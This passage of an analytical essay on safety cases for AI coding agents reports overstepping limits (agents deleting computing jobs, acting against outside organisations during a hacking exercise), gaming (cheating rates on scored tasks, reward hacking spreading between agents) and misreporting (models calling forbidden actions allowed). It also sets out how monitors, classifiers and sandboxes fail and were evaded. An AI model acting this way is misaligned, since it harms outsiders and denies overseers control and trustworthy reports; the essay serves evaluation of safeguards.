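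The warning in step 1 works only if the model heeds it, while the block in step 4 works regardless because it prevents the command from running. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

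When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does may look authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's own words.

### Refusals and filters that protect information

Some refusals protect confidentiality against the person asking, not against the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often attackers can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of the chemical tests and 2.9% of the biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates provide almost no evidence about whether the same model, working as an agent, would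 delete a shared file.

A filter on outgoing data also limits what outsiders learn. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Before the agent publishes code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or leak data, depending on the destination. In another case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

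Such a rule applies only when the classifier flags a transfer as a leak. In Anthropic's early tests on 1,000 synthetic leaks, many of them disguised, the classifier missed 5.7%.

### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a check works:

miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

false-alarm rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

Anthropic states that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The figure comes from a test on 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

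In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user may have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more missed actions to get far fewer interruptions.

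When dangerous actions are rare, most of a classifier's blocks can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose ten out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier blocks about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six is correct. People who review such flags may learn to dismiss them. This may have happened at Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to check its training environments for flaws. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than necessary.

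A miss rate also depends on which actions are tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test built on four administrative jobs, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 81%. The published rates imply that fixed rules allowed 51 of the 115 before the classifier could assess them. The classifier then missed 64 of the remaining 91 dangerous actions, or 70%. A language model labeled the actions, with some human checking, so some labels may be wrong. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% is too large for a safety case to include either figure without describing the test behind it.

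The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic similarly warns that the 7% doesn't describe real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

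### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. On a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker made up to 100 attempts and adapted each one to the results of earlier ones.

If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

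1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 100, this gives 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, even though the attackers could adapt. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% would give about 6%. Attacks may also never succeed on some test cases. "0.1%" is still a misleading summary of the risk to an agent that strangers can email as often as they like. If 20 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of success after 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

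Success rates averaged over attackers can also mislead. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of working, a person who made 1,260 would almost certainly succeed at least once. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at all. Many of the others may have made few attempts, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% average is probably too low for a determined and skilled attacker.

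### The rule of three

Testers often see no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result this unlikely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean trials, the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact answer is 0.299%.

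| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Failures per million actions at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | about 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | about 300 |

If an agent completes 1,000 test actions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A company whose agents take a million actions a month could therefore still face up to 3,000 failures a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.47%.

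The rule assumes that trials are independent, which they seldom are. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If all 720 were independent, the bound for each model would be about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure lies between these two, depending on how similar the repeats were.

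The zero result also shows little about what auto mode contributed, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, which is less than one in 720. The same test gives clearer evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without it and 5.83% with it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who could adapt to the newer models might do better.

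### When deployment differs from the test

The bound also assumes that actions in deployment resemble those in the test. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 trials, but a share d of its later work is of a kind that the test left out, where it fails at a rate f. Its overall failure rate is then at most

(1 − d) × 0.3% + d × f

If 2% of the work is new and the agent fails in half of it, the total failure rate could be about 1.3%, four times the original bound. The test gives no information about f, the failure rate on new work, so without other evidence the developer has to assume f = 1, which raises the bound to 2.3%. More trials of the old kind would shrink only the part of the bound that comes from old work.

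It is hard to know which situations a test leaves out. For example, Anthropic had never tested its models on the kind of situation that arose in its incidents, a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

Failures can also spread between agents that a developer has tested only one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks where an agent could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test of isolated agents might find a rate close to 2% and miss the 44% rate among agents with cheating neighbors.

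Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the first cheat, 34% of the agents cheated. A monitor that blocks an action but leaves it in a shared record may therefore not stop agents from copying it.

### What approval rates measure

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, or 97% in a newer count from August 2026. Most of the prompts concerned safe actions that users were right to approve, so these figures don't measure the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that users approve. If ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a user approves 930, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the ten the user approved.

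To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, a miss rate of 86.4%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

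These people worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. But the drop over the session suggests that habit is part of the problem, and habit probably affects developers too.

The study also shows how much each check adds to the other. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. If both had needed to approve each command, 110 would still have gone through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. A safety case that multiplies the two miss rates would therefore estimate a combined miss rate of 9.5%, but the measured rate was 10.4%. The difference is small here, but it matters more when a safety case multiplies the miss rates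 of several checks to reach a very low combined rate.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Both patterns suggest that people supervise an agent better when they judge its overall direction than when they judge each command. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to production systems.

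Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

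### How often models cheat

A developer who relies on the model's own restraint needs to know how often it breaks rules when nobody has attacked it. Gray Swan's tracker measures this with 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat to complete an ordinary task. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary, such as by deleting the other team's file. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other rates come from the tracker.

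| Model | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that scenario would see cheating far more often than 4% of the time.

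Some models from the same companies have higher rates in hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from AISI, which ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These models are older than those in the table and the tasks differ, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether models are improving.

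A monitor used to count cheats will miss some of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* estimates its monitor's miss rate on cheating examples that people found by hand, and treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. If a monitor missed 17% of cheats and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of about 15%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known cheats into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a monitor's judgment. This makes the count reliable for those cheats but not for others that an agent might invent.

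Asking a model whether it broke the rules is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said a forbidden action was allowed, though they may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and cheating increased in four. Even a model that never cheated in the 23 tasks would have a 95% upper confidence bound of about 12% on its cheating rate, so a clean record in this study would be weak evidence of restraint.

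### Ten runs out of 122

The AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations involved seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an accident, not a study designed to measure how often models act this way. AISI ran the models 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers that block hacking.

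Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. The rate varied greatly by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8.2% rate is specific to this mix of models and would have been different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or less often. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because even if all 44 runs were independent and the models identical, the upper bound on their rate would be about 7%.

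The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, and it declines to estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

The exercise itself was part of the cause. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

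The checks that worked came late. The activity began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test system until July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The test itself had no monitor, and AISI is now adding one that can flag or block actions as they happen. In the most serious case, the software project's maintainer stopped the attack by refusing the agent's code. AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Given how often the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, a safety case should not assume that the next maintainer will be as careful.

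### What a monitor cannot observe

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can use its actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor's miss rate measured in testing therefore applies in deployment only if the monitor receives the same evidence there.

AI monitors commonly read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, and expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make agents monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they expected.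 Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed one of the company's own incidents. A safety case that cites a monitor's miss rate therefore needs a new measurement of that rate for each new model.

Developers sometimes deliberately withhold evidence from a monitor. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This is a confidentiality control applied to the monitor. Anthropic chose it so that neither the agent nor outside text could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier also did worse on overeager actions when it received the full record. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which says that extra information cannot hurt a decision-maker that uses it optimally, because the classifier did not use the extra information well. The drawback is that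 when the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found the job number or made it up.

Reviewers who work after the fact may see only part of the record. Before its incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If a reviewer examines a share s of the runs and misses a share m of the bad ones it examines, the chance of catching any particular bad run is s × (1 − m), or about 8% with a 10% sample and a 17% miss rate. Even a complete log may not reveal a problem. Anthropic notes that when a prompt injection has led an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the agent reads them, although this slows the agent down.

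A strong sandbox can also hide an agent from security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer, so the security software detects only a single program and cannot inspect its contents.

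Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes monitoring during use from investigating incidents afterwards, and these logs help only with investigation. A company that relies on endpoint software to stop harmful programs cannot claim that the software will also stop harmful code inside Cowork's virtual machine. For that, it would need a monitor that runs inside the virtual machine or one that checks the agent's tool calls before they reach the virtual machine.

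## Where published safety arguments cross from one kind to the other

Some developers now publish safety arguments that use these safeguards. Anthropic issued a Risk Report in February 2026, an update on its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a second Risk Report in August. In each, it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument can fail even when all its evidence is sound, if the evidence concerns what a model can learn and the claim concerns what it will do. This mismatch is rare in Anthropic's published arguments. More often, they are weak because they rely on safeguards that nobody has tested against the harm in question, or on searches too narrow to support the conclusion.

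### Fallacies in safety cases

Safety engineers studied faulty steps in safety arguments long before AI developers wrote any. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reduced five general lists of fallacies to 33 that might appear in a safety case. They had first examined three real cases, including one for a European plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically. Two reviewers found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams. In 16 of these, the reasons given did not support the claim. For example, the planners claimed to have enough direct evidence that their design for training flight crews was valid, but three of their four premises stated only that parts of the training had been specified, which does not show that the design works.

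Finding fallacies takes judgment. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29, partly because one of them stopped marking repeats of the same step. Four entries in the classification are useful for arguments about AI agents:

- An irrelevant premise has no bearing on the claim it is meant to support.
- Omission of key evidence leaves a gap in an otherwise complete argument.
- Fallacious composition treats a system as safe because its parts are safe, without considering how the parts interact.
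- Arguing from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. The step is legitimate if someone has searched thoroughly for such evidence and found none.

The argument "The agent cannot read the file, so it cannot delete it" rests on an irrelevant premise. Adding the premise that the agent lacks permission to delete the file makes the conclusion follow, but it follows from that premise alone.

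The word "cannot" makes such steps easy to miss. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian science agency CSIRO, group limits on access, limits on tools, inability and refusal together as "capability-limited" claims. An author could use any of the four to claim that an agent cannot delete a database:

| Why the agent "cannot" delete the database | Kind of limit | Evidence that fits | What would end it |
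|---|---|---|---|
| It has no access to the database | Confidentiality for reading, behavioral for deleting | Separate attempts to read and to delete | Someone grants a permission |
| None of its tools can delete | Behavioral | A list of everything each tool accepts | A tool gains a function |
| It lacks the skill | Neither, because this is a fact about the model | Tests in which the model tries hard and fails | A more capable model |
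| It refuses | Behavioral | A refusal rate from many trials | A persuasive instruction |

It is reasonable to group the four together. Lee and colleagues write that their categories describe safety claims from several angles and can legitimately overlap. But it is a mistake to support one row of the table with evidence from another, for example by citing a failed attempt to read the database as proof that no tool can delete it.

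### How Anthropic uses its safeguards

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) separately assesses whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, because harm requires both. It considers six routes to serious harm. In one, the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. In another, it runs an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. Anthropic rates each mitigating factor as weak or moderate, and none as strong.

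| Safeguard | What Anthropic uses it to argue | Evidence | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls against theft of weights (February) | Outsiders are unlikely to steal a model and use it to make weapons | A list of security controls | Right kind |
| Controls against theft of weights (April) | The model is unlikely to copy itself to an outside server | A list of controls designed mainly against outsiders | Right kind, different attacker |
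| Sandboxes in training and testing (April) | The model would be somewhat likely to fail to break out | The design, and searches for gaps by the model itself | Right kind, with known misconfigurations |
| Sandboxes or blocking classifiers in internal work (April) | Harmful plans are slightly less likely to succeed | No evaluation against the six routes | Right kind, untested |
| Monitors that review records afterwards (April) | Most serious misbehavior would leave evidence | Tests on staged attacks and real incidents | Right kind, with known gaps |
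| Secrecy about the monitors' gaps (April) | The model is unlikely to evade the monitors | The model did not name the gaps when asked | Confidentiality evidence for a behavioral claim |

Only the last row crosses from one kind of evidence to the other. Anthropic also acknowledges that the other safeguards have limits. It thinks Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two safeguards on its most autonomous internal work, because the model had already bypassed earlier versions of those safeguards to take harmless actions.

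METR's criticisms likewise concern the strength of the evidence more than its kind. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the argument for Claude Opus 4.6, which rests on the same four claims as the February report's section on sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was unsure of the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognize artificial scenarios. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, since Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees.

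METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extends this kind of assessment to other developers. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of agents used inside these companies starting to operate outside the companies' control.

A low rating in one of Anthropic's reports may also cover less than a reader expects. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the causes of sabotage, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat it assessed. A company therefore cannot cite the April rating as evidence that an agent will not accidentally delete its database. Mythos Preview had twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. Anthropic's monitors flagged both incidents, but the next stage of review did not pass either on to staff, probably because it focused on the six routes to serious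 harm.

### Reading data, holding keys and reaching hosts

Three common inferences start from a limit on what an agent can read, hold or contact:

| Inference | Counterexample | What the argument leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot read the data, so it cannot damage it | An agent overwrites a file it has never opened | Evidence that the agent cannot write to or delete the data |
| It does not hold the key, so it lacks the power | A broker adds the key to every command the agent sends | Evidence about which commands the broker refuses |
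| It reaches only approved hosts, so it does only approved things | An agent uploads private files to an approved address | An inventory of what each approved host accepts |

The April update makes none of these inferences. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the actions Anthropic considers, and that limited access alone cannot rule out any of the six routes. It also writes that the model has no permission to manage access controls. This last claim is about power, and a reviewer can check it against the permission settings without finding out which keys the model has seen.

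OpenAI's design for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack comes closer to the third inference, because OpenAI treated containers that could reach only a package store as cut off from the internet. This is what Greenwell and colleagues call fallacious composition, because the containers were separate but all used the same store. They found a similar gap in a European study of air traffic safety, which argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region followed the rules, but did not consider what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to those in another.

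### "It does not know, so it will not act"

The April update relies on a version of this inference about monitors. Anthropic knows of ways to evade them and of agent activity they don't cover. It asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitors' most important weaknesses, and none of their answers included the ones it knew of. Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to exploit these weaknesses unless its prompt described them. The weaknesses would then have the same effect as a somewhat higher miss rate, because the model would avoid the monitors only by chance.

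Secrecy can support a claim of this kind, as it does for a random 128-bit token. But a weakness in monitoring software is easier to discover, because people can find it by studying and testing the software. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found several new weaknesses, though none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. The guessing bound gives no useful limit here, because nobody knows how likely a capable model is to think of a particular weakness.

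The models' failure to name the gaps is also only weak evidence that they don't know them. A model that wanted to evade the monitors would have a reason to hide any gap it found. Anthropic thinks other evidence makes such concealment unlikely, but the models' answers alone cannot rule it out.

A different test from the same exercise gives better evidence, because it concerns what a model can do once it has some of the secret. Models given varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy wrote attacks against the monitors, and the monitors scored 14 out of 15, though the test was small. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds another reason for confidence. The METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR infers that current models would find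 evasion very hard, which assumes that a model has to plan in writing and that a monitor reads the plan.

Anthropic concedes that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and that a model trained on poisoned data containing evasion instructions might be better at evading it. The argument therefore omits some key evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges this and lowers its confidence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the August report, in which newer models, including Mythos 5, also failed to name the monitoring's weaknesses when asked. thezvi proposes having Anthropic's strongest model and best people look for ways to switch the monitors off. The results would give direct evidence of how hard evasion is, and would remain relevant even if the current weaknesses became public.

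### "No leak was seen, so it behaves safely"

This inference has two faults. A lack of leaks is irrelevant to whether an agent deletes data, and a poor search may explain why nobody saw a leak. The August report's arguments avoid the first fault because they concern misbehavior in general, but several of them depend on how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the report to 14 August and its coverage to 15 July. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low. In a later model document, Anthropic (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

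*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims. The central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for checking on them. Many later claims depend on it. If models cannot hide a dangerous tendency and Anthropic has not observed one, they probably do not have one.

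How much this reasoning proves depends on the chance that Anthropic would have noticed. Let h be the probability, before any search, that a model has a certain dangerous tendency, and d the probability that the search would reveal it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Suppose h is 10% and the search finds nothing. The probability of the tendency falls to about 0.6% if the search had a 95% chance of revealing it, but only to about 8% if that chance was 20%. Greenwell and colleagues' definition makes an exception for thorough searches, which correspond to a high value of d.

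The incidents of 2026 suggest that d was low in one important setting. In April, Anthropic stated that its automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations. Its agents broke into outside organizations during evaluations and, as thezvi objects, Anthropic found these break-ins only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure. The office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked in a letter whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones. There was a fourth, whose transcripts Anthropic (2026) came across while gathering material for METR.

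Anthropic reviews only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At that rate, there would have to be about 350 bad events for a random sample to have an even chance of including one. The real chance is higher because Anthropic also reviews everything flagged by another monitor, which reads all the reasoning from the most common agent software.

To argue that it would notice an attack, Anthropic also relies on repetition. Suppose a model has n equally good opportunities and acts on each independently with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals

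(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

The probability that a model attacks exactly once is at most 44% with three opportunities and about 37% with many. A model is therefore more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give the monitors more than one chance to catch it. But this calculation assumes that the model's decisions are independent, and a rare prompt that triggers a single attack would break that assumption. If the harm is irreversible, catching a second attempt may also be too late, and Anthropic accepts that reviewing records afterwards is unsuitable for such harm.

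An absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety when some agent use is not monitored. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, which should increase d.

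METR's reviews contain both weak and stronger versions of this inference. In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which treats a lack of information as evidence. METR also cites the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field, together with its own tests, as a reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion. The lack of reports is reasonable support because many people were using the model and success on that scale would have been hard to overlook.

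### When confidentiality evidence is enough

In weight security, evidence about secrecy supports a claim about harm. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers that block help with weapons. Evidence that outsiders cannot obtain the weights therefore supports the claim that they cannot use a stolen copy. The February report correctly lists controls against theft under chemical and biological weapons.

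The evidence does not support the broader claim that nobody can use the model without its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Anthropic's models (about 50,000 people, according to ai.rud.is) used them without the classifiers that block biological weapons content. The weights stayed secure throughout, so the controls against theft could not have prevented misuse by this route. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Because a lack of flags could not show a lack of misuse, Anthropic searched the stored conversations with another model and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This review can support a claim that no misuse occurred, but only to the extent that the stored conversations are complete and the model detects misuse accurately.

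Controls against the theft of model weights also apply to a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, because the model has to read the weights and send them. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 18 days, which gives staff time to notice.

Anthropic designed these protections against most outside attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Mythos Preview works inside the company and sometimes receives fairly sensitive access, so it may be more like a sophisticated insider than an outside attacker. This fits Anthropic's rating of the protections as a weak factor against self-copying.

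For the risk that a model runs an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic, the company relies on monitoring the model's actions and on people noticing unexplained use of expensive processors. The April update does not cite weight security for this risk, since no weights need to leave the company.

### The defense from layered safeguards

Developers can reply that no single safeguard has to establish the whole claim. A sandbox may fail, a monitor may miss an action and a model may misbehave, but serious harm requires all three at once. Anthropic (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and a safeguard can reduce either one. A critic who rejects a risk report because one layer is weak therefore misses part of the argument.

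This defense is sound only if each layer acts on the harm in question and the developer knows how often the layers fail together. A safeguard that hides information but allows every deletion, for example, adds no protection against deletion. If one event can disable two layers, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

The April update contains a possible example of shared failure. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for gaps in its own sandboxes, and expects that an escape attempt by the model would be somewhat likely to fail unless the model consistently withheld the gaps it found. A model that wanted to escape would have a reason to withhold them. If it did, the model's restraint and the sandbox would fail for the same reason.

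### A corrected safety case for a coding agent

Consider a company whose coding agent handles 50,000 tasks a month. The company's draft safety case reads:

- Claim: the agent will not delete production data, meaning the live data that customers depend on.
- Argument: the agent never holds the database key.
- Evidence: testers made 1,000 attempts to extract the key through the agent, and all of them failed.

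The evidence is good, but it concerns only the key. To correct the argument, the company has to estimate how many deletions would get through. Suppose the agent tries to delete production data once per 10,000 tasks, or five times a month, and a monitor stops 83% of these attempts, the rate Anthropic measured for its own classifier on overeager actions. Then 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 deletions a month would get through.

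Now the company moves the key from the agent to a broker that passes on every request. The broker authenticates every deletion that the monitor misses, so the figure stays at 0.85 a month. If the company replaces this broker with one that checks each operation and wrongly passes one deletion in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.85 × 0.001 = 0.00085 a month, provided that the monitor and the broker fail independently.

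| Safeguards | Expected deletions per month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Almost certain |
| Monitor | 0.85 | Over 99.9% |
| Monitor, with the key behind a broker that passes every request | 0.85 | Over 99.9% |
| Monitor and checking broker, failing independently | 0.00085 | About 1% |
| Monitor and checking broker, with both switched off for 1% of tasks | 0.051 | About 46% |

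The yearly figures assume that attempts occur independently of each other.

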